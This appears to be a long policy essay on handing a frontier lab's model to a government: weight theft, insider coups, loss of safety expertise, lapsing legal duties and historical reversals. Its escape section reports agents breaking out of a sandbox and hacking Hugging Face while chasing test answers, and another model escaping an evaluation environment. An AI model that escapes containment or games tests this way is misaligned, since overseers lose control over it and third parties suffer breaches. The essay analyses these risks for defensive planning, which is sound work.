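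Even a move to a safer place can raise the risk at first. Suppose, with invented numbers, that thieves have a 1% chance each month of getting the weights from Corvus and a 0.3% chance of getting them from a government facility. If both sites hold copies for four months, the chance of a theft is

$$1 - (0.99 \times 0.997)^4 \approx 5.1\%$$

compared with 3.9% if the weights had stayed at Corvus. The facility then lowers the risk by 0.7 percentage points a month, so it makes up the difference in less than two months. But if rivals try twice as hard during the move, the chance of a theft rises to about 10%, and the facility needs almost nine months to make up for it. By then the model may be out of date.

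### Six months at Corvus

Suppose Corvus moves its best model to a government facility, which then becomes part of a joint project with two allies. Doing this in six months would be very fast, since Urenco took about 32.

| Month | What happens | Theft | Seizure | Escape by the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Corvus lists its files; the government vets its staff | The list shows a spy where every copy is | A few officials choose who gets access | Staff distracted by the move miss warnings |
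| 2 | Couriers take the weights to the facility | Engineers leave extra copies on drives and test machines | Whoever holds the drives has the model | Engineers first run the model behind untested barriers |
| 3 | Both sites run the model | Thieves can choose the weaker site | Corvus and the ministry both give orders | Each site assumes the other is watching |
| 4 | Corvus deletes its copies | Somebody forgets a backup | A few officials have sole access | Corvus's monitoring team stands down |
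| 5 | Allied engineers arrive; a second site opens abroad | An ally has cleared a spy | The host country could take the site | The link between sites is a new way out |
| 6 | A joint council takes charge | Former staff still have working passwords | Officials refuse to give up their access | The council has never practised a shutdown |

Deleting Corvus's copies in month four makes theft harder but leaves the government as the only holder of the model. Some other problems are easier to fix. Corvus could rehearse the whole move with an old model whose theft would do little harm, and the agreement could name one person for each hour who has authority to shut the model down.

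### Theft by outsiders

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5, by the attackers each should withstand. SL1 should stop amateurs, and SL2 should stop professionals looking for easy targets. SL3 should stop criminal syndicates and disloyal insiders. SL4 should stop the ordinary operations of leading state agencies, and SL5 should stop the top-priority operations of the most capable states.

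RAND interviewed 32 experts and listed 38 ways to gain access to a model's weights. Attackers have already used most of these methods on other targets. Eight of the methods are probably feasible only for states. The experts disagreed most about what the strongest states can do, but they generally agreed that insiders are a serious danger.

Several of the 38 methods become easier during a move, including finding a less secure copy, placing a spy among new staff, and misusing access that the organisation itself approved. A move also weakens two protections that RAND counts on. Frontier weights take up terabytes, so a large unexpected transfer should stand out, but large transfers are normal during a move. Most staff can use a model through an interface that doesn't let them read the file, but somebody has to copy the whole file to move it.

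RAND knew of one case, and arguably two, in which somebody leaked one of the most capable models of its time. In 2023 Meta gave the weights of its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and within about a week somebody had posted them online. The more doubtful case was in 2024, when the French company Mistral blamed a leak on an employee of one of its customers. Both leaks apparently came from people outside the lab who had legitimate access, which suggests that any plan to give partners full copies risks further leaks.

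No lab seems close to SL5. In announcing its new safety policy in February, Anthropic (2026) quoted RAND's judgement that SL5 was "currently not possible". It planned "moonshot" research on security and central records, which AI would search for suspicious behaviour by staff or other AI systems. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company now thinks some of its old commitments, such as meeting a RAND security level, make sense only if competitors match them. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz says in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the policy recommends SL4 for the industry, with protection against insiders up to and including the chief executive.

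In May, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* described encryption, staff screening and a requirement that several people approve access to unreleased weights. In its security section, OpenAI doesn't claim to meet any of RAND's security levels. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), written outside the labs, is a first draft of what the highest of those levels would require of a data centre.

A government facility might not reach SL5 quickly either. RAND points out that several American intelligence agencies have suffered severe breaches. A later RAND report explains that know-how is even harder to guard than weights because it is spread across code, documents, messages and people's heads. In October, Mowshowitz reported in *AI #192* that security testers had got into Anthropic's Slack, its internal messaging system, through flaws in other companies' software. Moving only the weights to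 a guarded site would not prevent that kind of breach.

Wiblin's suspicion that China is already stealing American weights has not been proven publicly. The main official accusations are about distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on another model's answers. The NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) accused six companies of doing this through millions of requests, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. China rejected these accusations, according to CNN's *US claims Chinese AI firms are carrying out 'industrial-scale' theft*. A joint report of 20 November from the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that much of China's apparent progress depends on capabilities extracted from American models. That report has a classified annex, so the public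 can't judge all the evidence.

Distillation can produce a good imitation of a model without taking its weights. Alper reports in *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA* that few cases of hackers stealing the weights themselves are known. On 30 September, Representative Ro Khanna asked five American companies for data on every known attempt. Google's threat researchers say hackers increasingly target weights and other AI assets, so some attempts seem likely. The small number of confirmed thefts is only mildly reassuring, since national security experts told RAND that the public never hears about most attacks by the best-resourced states.

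### Fuchs and Khan

Klaus Fuchs, a German physicist and communist, fled to Britain in 1933. He joined the British bomb programme in 1941 and soon began passing its secrets to the Soviet Union. In December 1943 he went to the United States with other British scientists under the Quebec Agreement, and in August 1944 he moved to Los Alamos, where he worked on the plutonium bomb. In June 1945 he gave a Soviet courier a detailed description of it. The first Soviet bomb was a close copy of that design, and historians often estimate that espionage saved the Soviet Union a year or two.

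Fuchs got into the Manhattan Project because Britain vetted its own team and General Groves accepted its word. British security officers had seen a 1934 German report that called Fuchs a communist, but they gave it little weight because it came from the Nazis. At Los Alamos, he could learn about much more than his own work because Oppenheimer encouraged scientists to discuss problems across teams. His confession in January 1950 wrecked talks about restoring atomic cooperation between Britain and the United States.

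A. Q. Khan, the Pakistani metallurgist behind the theft of Urenco's designs, worked for a Dutch subcontractor. In 1974 Urenco's partners were comparing Dutch and German centrifuges and needed the German designs translated into Dutch. Khan's employer sent him to Almelo for sixteen days to help, although he wasn't cleared for such secret work. Dutch officials became suspicious and had him moved to another job in October 1975, but didn't arrest him. He left for Pakistan in December with designs and the names of suppliers. Ruud Lubbers, a Dutch minister at the time, said thirty years later that the CIA had asked the Dutch to let Khan go so that it could watch him. Khan's network later sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea.

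Germany lost its design through a Dutch subcontractor it had not chosen, whose job existed only because the countries were combining their work. A joint AI project would create many similar jobs, such as converting code to run on another country's chips. A thief would also benefit sooner than Khan did, since Pakistan needed several years to build a working enrichment plant from his documents.

### Soviet weapons after 1991

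When the Soviet Union dissolved in December 1991, it had around 30,000 nuclear warheads. The army brought the smaller, tactical weapons back to Russia by May 1992, and Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan later gave up the strategic missiles left on their territory. No one has confirmed the theft of a complete warhead.

Thieves stole bomb material after the Soviet Union collapsed. Soviet security had relied on closed cities, secret police and the difficulty of finding a buyer, but after the collapse wages went unpaid and borders opened. In 1992 Leonid Smirnov, an engineer at a plant near Moscow, took home about 1.5 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium, in amounts small enough to fall within the plant's allowance for normal losses. Police found the uranium by chance when they arrested him with neighbours who had stolen some batteries. A year later, a naval officer broke into a padlocked store near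 Murmansk and took about 4.5 kilograms of less enriched uranium.

Before the Soviet Union formally ended, US Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar persuaded Congress to let the Pentagon spend up to $400 million on securing and destroying Soviet weapons. The Nunn–Lugar programme paid for safer railway wagons, storage, and the dismantling of missiles, while a related centre in Moscow gave weapons scientists civilian work. In 1994 an American team flew about 600 kilograms of highly enriched uranium out of a poorly protected plant in Kazakhstan. By the time Russia let the main agreement lapse in 2013, the Pentagon counted more than 7,600 deactivated warheads.

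The United States paid to protect Soviet nuclear weapons that had been aimed at it, because it feared thieves and terrorists more than the Russian government. A rival might help protect an AI handover for the same reason. But the United States had little use for stolen Soviet warheads because it had plenty of its own, whereas a rival lab could learn a lot from Corvus's weights. A rival's help with guards and fences is therefore easier to accept than help that requires access to the computers.

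In August 1991, a few months before the Soviet Union collapsed, senior officials tried to seize control. They held President Gorbachev at his holiday home and took the briefcase he would have used to authorise a nuclear strike. Their coup failed within three days, partly because elite troops were unwilling to storm the Russian parliament.

### Seizure by insiders

Unlike those troops, AI might not refuse. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-enabled coups*, argue that a small group, or even one person, could use advanced AI to take over an established democracy. They think the most likely plotters are leaders of AI projects, heads of state and military officials. According to the paper's summary, even dictators currently depend on other people to fight and run the government, and AI could end that dependence.

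Davidson and colleagues describe three ways people could use AI to seize power. Leaders could openly build an AI workforce that obeys them personally. Someone could train secret loyalties into AI systems that everybody else trusts. Or a few people could keep the best systems for planning, weapons design, persuasion and hacking to themselves, and use them to gain power until a coup becomes possible.

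A handover gives plotters a chance to try each of these. The ministry has to decide whose orders Corvus's model will follow, and while everyone is busy with the move, a minister could write rules that tell the model to follow his. The engineers who retrain the model for government work could add a hidden loyalty. After month four, the officials inside the facility would have exclusive access and could cite secrecy to justify keeping others out. A rule that the model must obey all lawful orders, similar to the clause the Pentagon wanted from Anthropic, would help only if someone other than the plotters decided what was lawful.

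Davidson and colleagues want AI projects to make and enforce rules against misuse, check their systems for secret loyalties, and share their best systems with several stakeholders. They want governments to set principles for their own use of AI, oversee the projects more closely, and buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers. A national project that absorbed every lab would rule out this last safeguard, because it would leave no independent suppliers.

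No one has staged such a coup, so the case for these safeguards rests on reasoning about future AI. The case is strongest if AI can replace soldiers and officials, not just advise a few conspirators. But rules for a handover are much easier to write before it happens, when nobody has exclusive access they want to protect.

A coup could also help AI systems with goals of their own. One commenter in a LessWrong discussion of *AI-enabled coups* argues that plotters would have to trust AI to seize power for them, and couldn't easily have people control it at the same time.

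### Escape by the AI system

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face is the best public evidence that an experienced lab can fail to contain its own AI. According to Outlook Business' *OpenAI has strengthened isolation and network controls after the Hugging Face incident*, OpenAI's agents were trying to find the answers to a cybersecurity test when they used a previously unknown software flaw to leave an isolated environment. They then broke into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI took four more days to find that its agents were probably responsible.

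OpenAI wanted the test to measure the most the models could do, so it left out filters that normally stop dangerous hacking and included a research prototype trained to refuse less (described in Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026)). The incident is therefore weaker evidence of how a released model would behave. The agents also seem to have been trying to get a better test result, and there is no public evidence that they copied their own weights. But the barriers that failed were supposed to hold regardless of what the agents were trying to do.

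Moonshot, a Chinese developer, has the same problem as OpenAI. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Moonshot's Kimi K3 model broke out of a test environment at the UK's AI Security Institute, though it didn't try to hack other companies' websites.

The repairs suggest how much work a new facility would need to do before the weights arrived. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company's monitoring had not covered every run in which models could use tools. The company stopped the riskiest work, then reviewed each type of task before letting it resume. It isolated untrusted code from the internet and other internal networks, and added automated monitors that examine the models' activity and alert staff to likely security violations. Staff are supposed to stop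 the activity if they can't rule out a real problem within 30 minutes. The monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored, so a facility that devotes 10,000 chips to running the model would need about 2,000 more.

Many of these safeguards could lapse during a handover. An alarm might reach a Corvus engineer who no longer has permission to stop the model, or a new official who doesn't know what the alarm means. The government might also ask for a version with fewer refusals, much like OpenAI's prototype, before its own barriers were ready. Engineers should test the facility before the model arrives, using weaker models that try to get out.

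The facility would also need a fast way to reach senior officials. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* suggests copying CRITIC, an American system for urgent intelligence. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time a warning took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one hour. That is fast for a government but slower than OpenAI's half-hour limit.

### Do more partners make a model safer?

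Each partner that holds a full copy of a model is another place it can be stolen from. The cases of Fuchs and Khan support this argument, as do the leaks of LLaMA and Mistral's model. But keeping the work within one country would not have kept the atomic secret. The Soviet Union learned about the plutonium bomb not only from Fuchs, who came to Los Alamos with the British mission, but also from Theodore Hall, a young American physicist there.

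Hadshar and Davidson, by contrast, argued against merging the labs because a single holder would be an easier target for a coup. With several holders, those outside the plot could object, withhold something the plotters need, or use their own AI to resist.

These arguments conflict less if partners share the power to approve uses of the model without each holding a copy. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each site has a 5% chance of theft in a given year, that each government has a 3% chance of falling to people who would use the model for a coup, and that these events are independent.

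| Arrangement | Chance of a theft | Chance that plotters can use the model |
|---|---|---|
| One copy, one government | 5% | 3% |
| Three full copies, one for each government | 14.3% | 8.7%, though the other two could resist with theirs |
| One copy, two of three governments must approve its use | 5% | 0.3% |

The last arrangement looks best on both counts, but the figure of 0.3% is too optimistic. The country that hosts the copy could send in its army, one of the 38 methods on RAND's list, and then try to get around the approvals. Allied governments might also fall for the same reason, for example if one political movement wins power in all of them. The partners' engineers still need some access to check what the model is doing, so a spy among them could steal something even without a full copy.

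A leak is usually easier to recover from than a coup, because a stolen model goes out of date, while people who took over a government with AI might keep power for decades. So if Corvus and the government have to choose between more leaks and a higher chance of a coup, they should bring the allies in earlier, unless the model could help someone make a biological weapon. In month three, before Corvus deletes its copies, they could give the allies the power to block uses of the model. They could hold off on the second site until the first has run safely for a while.

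## Keeping safety expertise through a move into government

Even if Corvus's weights reach the government facility without being stolen, the new owner may not know how to keep the model safe. Corvus's staff can hand over their manuals, but they would find it harder to explain why one test tends to give false alarms, or which of last spring's strange results deserved attention. People use this tacit knowledge in their work without being able to write all of it down.

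The United States has lost tacit knowledge about its nuclear weapons. From about 2000 it needed more Fogbank, a secret material used in one type of warhead, but it had kept few records from the 1980s, and nearly everyone who had made the material had retired or left. Engineers built a new plant and followed the surviving instructions, but the product wasn't right. They eventually found that the old process had left an essential impurity in one ingredient, which modern cleaning removed. The original staff hadn't known this either, so better manuals wouldn't have helped.

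A new owner also needs Corvus's evaluation suites (its collections of tests for dangerous abilities) and its records of accidents and near misses. Corvus can copy these in an afternoon, but its engineers don't automatically keep their standing to delay a release when they move. Someone whose objection would have stopped a launch at Corvus may arrive at the ministry as a junior contractor. Outside testers may also lose access once the work becomes secret.

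Suppose, with invented numbers, that Corvus has 40 safety tasks that need experience, and three people know how to do each. If each person has an independent 50% chance of leaving during the move, the expected number of tasks that nobody can do afterwards is

$$40 \times 0.5^3 = 5$$

Training two more people for each task beforehand would reduce this to about one. But colleagues often leave together, especially if they object to the new owner, so the real loss could be larger.

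### Los Alamos after the war

Los Alamos belonged to the government throughout the Manhattan Project, but it still lost much of its expertise when the war ended. Oppenheimer resigned as director in October 1945, and universities wanted their scientists back. The staff shrank by more than half over the following year or so. Norris Bradbury, the new director, agreed to stay for six months and remained until 1970. He had to recruit people while the town's water pipes froze and Congress was still debating who would run atomic energy.

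The civilian Atomic Energy Commission took over in January 1947. That April it told President Truman that the country had no assembled atomic bombs. The civilian assembly teams had broken up, and the military hadn't finished training replacements. The government owned all the parts and drawings but couldn't have used a bomb at short notice.

Passing on tacit knowledge was dangerous too. On 21 May 1946 the physicist Louis Slotin was showing his intended successor, Alvin Graves, how to bring a plutonium core close to a chain reaction. Slotin held two halves of a metal shell apart with a screwdriver. The screwdriver slipped, and he died of radiation poisoning nine days later. Los Alamos then stopped doing these experiments by hand and developed remote controls, which depended much less on one person's skill.

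Los Alamos recovered fairly quickly. The government paid for better housing, and some of the scientists who had left returned in the summers as consultants. In spring 1948 the laboratory tested new bomb designs in the Pacific. The University of California continued to run Los Alamos under contract, so the scientists there worked for a university rather than the army or the civil service. In 1949 a subsidiary of AT&T began running Sandia, the laboratory that took over much of the engineering, under a similar arrangement.

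A useful arrangement for AI would be for the government to own the weights and the building while the safety staff stayed on a contractor's payroll. When Los Alamos changed contractors in 2006, most of the staff kept their jobs under the new contractor. But even a recovery in two and a half years would be too slow for frontier AI, where a model can go out of date in months.

A contractor's managers may also ignore their experts. In 2011, Los Alamos technicians put eight plutonium rods dangerously close together to take a photograph. Around that time, most of the small team that worked to prevent accidental chain reactions at the laboratory left, partly because they thought managers didn't listen to them. The director stopped most work at the plutonium facility in 2013, and the work took several years to resume fully.

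### Finding people who will work for the state

Some AI researchers would refuse to join a military project. In April 2026 more than 560 Google employees signed a letter against military work, but they were only about 0.3% of the parent company's workforce, and signing a letter is much easier than resigning. In 2018 thousands of Google staff protested against a Pentagon project that used AI to analyse drone footage. Only about a dozen reportedly resigned, though Google did not renew the contract. A national project that lost few people overall might still have trouble if most of them worked on safety.

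Pay is another obstacle. The UK AI Security Institute, which the government set up in 2023 to test advanced models, adds a technical allowance to ordinary civil-service salaries. Its job notices in 2025 offered up to £145,000, more than half of it from the allowance. Senior researchers can earn far more at a lab, but the institute has recruited people from OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

CAISI, its American counterpart, has had much less money. It received $10 million a year from 2024 to 2026, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. If each employee cost $250,000, including overheads, that would pay for 40 people and leave nothing for computing. A bill from Representative Jay Obernolte would provide $20 million a year, though he thinks the centre will need closer to $100 million. CAISI has also used a faster hiring procedure because of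 a "severe shortage of candidates", according to its job notice *Member of Technical Staff, Frontier Assessment*.

The people with the most relevant experience often come from the labs, which can count against them. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* cites a Washington Post report that officials removed Collin Burns as CAISI director in April after the White House realised he had worked for Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned about three months later. A government that took over a lab would need hundreds of people with backgrounds like Burns's.

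By November the centre had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), still had no permanent director, and had stopped publishing its test results. Two former officials said its staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Critics fear that officials could soften the centre's findings to please the industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring it more of the influence and money it needs.

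### How Britain lost its early access

In September 2026 the Trump administration asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the UK AI Security Institute until American authorities had reviewed them. A British official confirmed the request, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. The stated aim was to ensure the models were secure before the companies shared them. Anthropic had already kept the latest version of Mythos from the institute without explaining why.

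The administration reversed its position in October. *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models, Telegraph says* (2026) reported that American labs could again give the institute models before release. Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, had lobbied for this. When reporters asked whether the agreement would last, he said countries that relied on others' technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*.

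The interruption was short, and an American review before foreign testing isn't unreasonable in itself. But the request came from the country whose models the institute was testing, and the institute had no legal right to insist on access. If the US government owned the lab, it could stop the testing without asking a company to cooperate. Allies that want to keep testing after a handoff should secure that right in a treaty that limits any security review to a fixed number of days.

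### Legal duties that would lapse

A few recent laws require outside scrutiny of frontier AI, but they mostly apply to companies. California's SB 53 covers developers that use more than $10^{26}$ operations to train a model, and its main duties apply to those whose revenue, together with their affiliates', exceeded $500 million in the previous year. These large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it, and can face a penalty of up to $1 million if they don't. This gives safety staff some legal support for delaying a release when the framework requires it, although the law doesn't let California block the release.

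California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) applies to a "person" who develops a frontier model. A federal agency doesn't easily fit that term, and it probably doesn't have revenue in the ordinary sense. The law also excludes "lawful activity of the federal government" from the risks that developers must assess. In any case, states generally can't regulate the federal government unless Congress agrees.

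New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* takes effect on 1 January 2027 (New York State Senate, 2026). Its definition of a "person" covers various kinds of company and "any other nongovernmental organization" (New York State Assembly, 2026). A government agency would therefore fall outside the Act, though a government-owned company might not.

| Duty | If Corvus keeps the model and works for the government | If a federal agency runs the model |
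|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework and follow it (California, New York) | Continues | Lapses |
| Report on each new model by the time of release (California, New York) | Continues | Lapses |
| Send the state regular summaries of risks from internal use (California, New York) | Continues | Lapses |
| Report critical incidents within 15 days (California) or 72 hours (New York) | Continues | Lapses |
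| Protect safety staff who report dangers (California) | Continues | Lapses; federal whistleblower rules may apply |
| Name major owners, with an update if the model changes hands (New York) | Continues | Lapses |
| Test and secure the most powerful general-purpose models, and report serious incidents (EU) | Continues for models on the EU market | Continues if the agency offers the model in the EU |

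Some of the duties California imposes on Corvus could lapse even if the company stayed private. SB 53 doesn't apply where it "strictly conflicts" with a contract between a developer and a federal body. A contract that prohibited Corvus from disclosing an accident could therefore remove its duty to report the accident to the state. The New York law has no equivalent clause, although a federal secrecy law could still override it.

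Both state laws also count the theft of weights as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury. If a spy copied the model during the handover and nobody was hurt, Corvus might not have to report the theft under this rule.

Whether the EU AI Act applies to a system depends more on its use than on its owner. The Act's definition of a provider includes a "public authority, agency or other body", according to SpringLex's *Article 2 Scope* (2024). But Article 2(3), which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. *Recital 24* confirms that the exclusion covers both public and private bodies. Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception* predicts disputes because national security is hard to distinguish from public security.

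Article 2(3) exempts AI systems for these purposes but doesn't mention general-purpose models, which have separate duties under the Act. A government that sold access to its model in Europe would probably still have to meet those duties. If it kept the model at home, most of them wouldn't apply, because it would never place the model on the EU market.

### Seven features for a government project

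A government could replace much of this with its own rules. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (September 2025) proposes seven features for a US project but takes no position on whether the US should have one.

| Feature | Main recommendation | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Information escalation | Reports at set intervals, after increases in compute, and when dangerous abilities appear | Technical staff usually see a danger first |
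| Pause protocols | Any member of the technical staff can stop a training run | Waiting for senior approval could take too long |
| Board oversight | A civilian board of experts whose decisions are binding | Leaders can ignore advice |
| Audit and risk monitoring | Separate teams check the safety work and estimate the risk | People who manage a risk may underestimate it |
| Verification | A team outside the secret project develops ways to check treaties | The project may need to agree a halt with rivals |
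| Intelligence and crisis planning | A separate office tracks rivals and prepares for emergencies | Developers have a motive to exaggerate a rival's progress |
| Automated research | Limits on how much AI may speed up its own development | People can't review work that moves too fast |

How often staff have to report depends heavily on the testing rule. According to the paper, OpenAI's policy called for new tests after each doubling of effective compute, which counts improvements in methods as well as computing power, while Google DeepMind's called for them after a sixfold increase. If effective compute grew a hundredfold, OpenAI's rule would require six rounds of tests and Google DeepMind's would require two.

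An engineer worried about a training run could stop it by telling a designated contact, who would not interact with the model in case it had learned to manipulate people. The engineer might then have to justify the pause in writing within an hour, and increasingly senior people would have to approve longer pauses. The paper compares this with Toyota's factories, where any worker can stop the production line. A spy could also use this power to slow the project, but requiring senior approval after the first hour would limit the damage.

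Congress would give the board power over large training runs and the internal use of new models. Before each important step, a supermajority of the board would have to accept the developers' safety case, meaning an argument with evidence that the step is safe enough. The paper proposes making experts full members because the four physicists who advised on the use of the atomic bomb had no vote. Other officials would decide how to use AI against rivals, so that the board doesn't become too powerful.

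The paper accepts that nobody can yet write a full safety case for models much more advanced than those of 2025, so the project would probably have to pause if it followed its own rules. Pausing would be sensible, but a government that took over the labs to beat China might weaken the rules instead. The paper concentrates on procedures and says little about how to persuade experienced people to stay.

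### Could a government do better than the labs?

The paper argues that the people running a single government project could set one threshold for pausing without worrying that a less careful American company would overtake them. This is an advantage over private labs, some of which now want mandatory testing because they don't trust their competitors to be careful.

Governments also run some dangerous technology very safely, even under military secrecy. The US Navy has operated nuclear reactors at sea since 1955 and reports no reactor accident in that time. One office is responsible for its reactors from design to disposal. Hyman Rickover led the programme for more than thirty years, and his successors serve eight-year terms, whereas CAISI lost two directors in about three months.

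Aviation is weaker evidence about government takeovers, because private airlines fly most passengers while the government sets the rules. It is still a good model for keeping incident records. Pilots can report their mistakes in confidence to NASA, which cannot punish them, and separate investigators examine serious accidents. An AI project could copy both arrangements.

But public agencies face pressures too, including commercial ones. In January 1986, engineers at a NASA contractor advised against launching the space shuttle *Challenger* in cold weather. NASA managers challenged the advice, the contractor's managers withdrew it, and seven astronauts died. NASA had a schedule to keep and was competing with the European company Arianespace to launch commercial satellites.

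American nuclear weapons plants are a closer precedent for the legal gap. For decades the government supervised its own plants without the outside licensing that applied to commercial reactors. Congress didn't create an independent safety board for the weapons plants until 1988. The next year the FBI raided Rocky Flats, a government plutonium plant near Denver, and its contractor later pleaded guilty to environmental crimes.

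A law that moves a lab into government should therefore recreate the duties that would lapse. It could require incidents, including the theft of model weights even if nobody is hurt, to be reported to an independent inspector and to members of Congress with security clearances. It could also pay Corvus's safety staff to stay for a year. Corvus's monitoring team should keep working until the government's team has found a series of planted faults without its help.

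## How transfers of control have been undone

A few years after taking over Corvus, a government might want to give the lab back, or the countries sharing its model might fall out with each other. Governments have reversed several comparable transfers. They could usually return property and legal powers, but they couldn't take back what people had learned in the meantime, which matters far more than the property in the case of AI.

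### The American railways

In December 1917, with trains jammed outside the eastern ports and coal running short, President Wilson took control of the railways. A law of March 1918 guaranteed the owners a rent based on their recent income and the return of their property in about the same condition. It also required federal control to end within 21 months of the ratification of a peace treaty.

The railway unions wanted permanent public ownership, and the head of the federal railway administration asked for five more years of federal control. Congress agreed to neither. Wilson gave the railways back on 1 March 1920, after 26 months. The 21-month limit on federal control had not yet begun to run, because it started only when the peace treaty was ratified and the Senate had rejected the treaty.

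The railroad owners got their tracks back, but a new law gave federal regulators power over minimum rates, new lines and share issues, so part of the wartime control became permanent.

### American uranium enrichment

The US government had enriched uranium since the Manhattan Project. In 1992 Congress moved the work to a government-owned corporation, USEC, which the government sold to investors in July 1998 for about $1.9 billion. The Cold War was over, and the armed forces no longer needed new weapons-grade uranium.

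USEC's old plants used far more electricity than Urenco's centrifuges. It closed the last one in 2013, filed for bankruptcy in March 2014, and emerged that September as Centrus. The closure left the United States without a commercial enrichment plant that used American technology. Urenco's plant in New Mexico could supply power stations, but its uranium could be used only for peaceful purposes. The government still owned the old sites and had to clean them up. When Centrus began enriching uranium under a government contract in October 2023, it had 16 centrifuges. The government had taken about six years to sell the business, and rebuilding the lost capacity will take much longer.

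### Intelsat

Intelsat faced competition from domestic satellites in the 1970s, regional ones in the 1980s and fibre-optic cables in the 1990s. Forethought explains that competition forced Intelsat to lower prices in rich countries, and that its rules against price discrimination extended the cuts to poorer countries, where it could otherwise have charged much more. Rich members lost interest in the arrangement, and the United States also had less reason to court developing countries once the Cold War ended.

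In March 2000 Congress passed a law that would restrict Intelsat's access to the American market unless it privatized. In July 2001 the satellites and contracts passed to a private company, and the members' telephone companies received shares in it. A small intergovernmental body remained to check that the company kept serving poorer countries. The United States, which had founded Intelsat, did much to end it as an intergovernmental operator, but by then its members could buy the same service elsewhere.

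### Britain and Euratom

Britain withdrew from Euratom, which carries out nuclear inspections, as part of leaving the European Union. Probably few voters in the 2016 referendum had those inspections in mind, but the government considered the two memberships legally linked and gave notice for both on 29 March 2017. Britain left both on 31 January 2020 and followed Euratom's rules until the end of that year.

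Britain used those 45 months to pass a safeguards law, set up an inspection service within its nuclear regulator, and sign new agreements with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United States, Canada and Australia. Euratom gave up its legal ownership of nuclear material in Britain, and the material stayed where it was. This was the most orderly of the five reversals, partly because British operators already had the right to use the material and partly because the long notice gave officials time to replace Euratom's arrangements.

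### The Iran agreement

Under the 2015 nuclear agreement, Iran limited its enrichment to 3.67% in return for sanctions relief. It shipped about 11 tonnes of enriched uranium to Russia and put roughly two-thirds of its centrifuges into storage. President Trump, who had opposed the agreement as a candidate, announced on 8 May 2018 that the United States would leave it. The agreement was a set of political commitments rather than a treaty, so he didn't need a vote in Congress. The United States had fully restored its sanctions by November.

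Iran passed the 2015 nuclear agreement's 3.67% limit on uranium enrichment in July 2019 and reached 60% in April 2021. Britain, France and Germany used the agreement's "snapback" procedure to restore UN sanctions in September 2025, three months after Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites. Iran responded by halting a new inspection deal, according to Castanet's *UN watchdog hasn't been able to verify Iran's stockpile*. In October it declared the agreement over, mainly because of the sanctions (Diario de Pernambuco's *Relatório da AIEA revela preocupação com as instalações nucleares do Irã* (2026)).

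By 13 November 2026 the IAEA still couldn't locate 440.9 kilograms of highly enriched uranium or 8,599.6 kilograms of less enriched material (The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*). It had lost track of the declared stock more than a year earlier. The agency's board had referred Iran to the UN Security Council in September (Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*). The bombing makes it hard to say how much of this resulted from the American withdrawal. But Iran had enriched uranium to 60% four years before the bombing, and its engineers will keep that experience whatever happens to the uranium.

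### Why the arrangements ended

| Case | Founding motive faded | Competitors outside | Change of government or a popular vote | Exit or expiry rule | Time to reverse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Railways | Yes | No | Partly | Promised return after the war | About 2 months from Wilson's announcement |
| Enrichment | Yes | Yes | No | None | About 6 years from the 1992 law |
| Intelsat | Yes | Yes | No | None used | 16 months from the American law |
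| Euratom | No | No | Yes | Used | 45 months from notice |
| Iran | No | No | Yes | None used | 6 months for American sanctions |

A new government can end an arrangement within months, whereas members usually have years to notice a fading motive or new competitors. Americans will elect a president five times before 2045, the latest date at which MacAskill's interim treaty would give way to permanent terms.

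Competition could also come much sooner in AI than it did in satellites. Intelsat kept its near-monopoly for over a decade, whereas Amodei thinks Chinese labs are already close behind American ones. If outsiders caught up with an AI consortium, its members might see little point in continuing to share power or follow safety rules their competitors ignored.

Exit clauses seem to have mattered less than one might expect. Britain used one to leave the European Union, but the United States left the Iran nuclear agreement, which had none. A clause mainly affects how much warning the other members get and what the leaving member has to do first.

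### What nobody can give back

Suppose the government returns Corvus to its owners after three years. It can give back the shares, chips and offices. It can also promise to delete its copies of the weights, but nobody can prove that none remain. Officials will remember how Corvus trained its models, and some of its best researchers may have moved to other labs.

A bigger problem for an international project is that its breakup could spread frontier AI to more countries. If one country had it at the start and three countries trained engineers and received the weights, all three might have it afterward. The United States could then face more rivals than if it had never shared. This is a serious argument against giving every partner full access, although several countries with frontier AI could at least restrain one another.

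The former partners would also need chips. MacAskill's design puts half the compute in the United States and half in the other eight founding countries, an average of about 6% each, so after a breakup the United States would have eight times as much as the average partner. The partners could run existing models, but they would probably have to pool their data centres to keep up with newer models.

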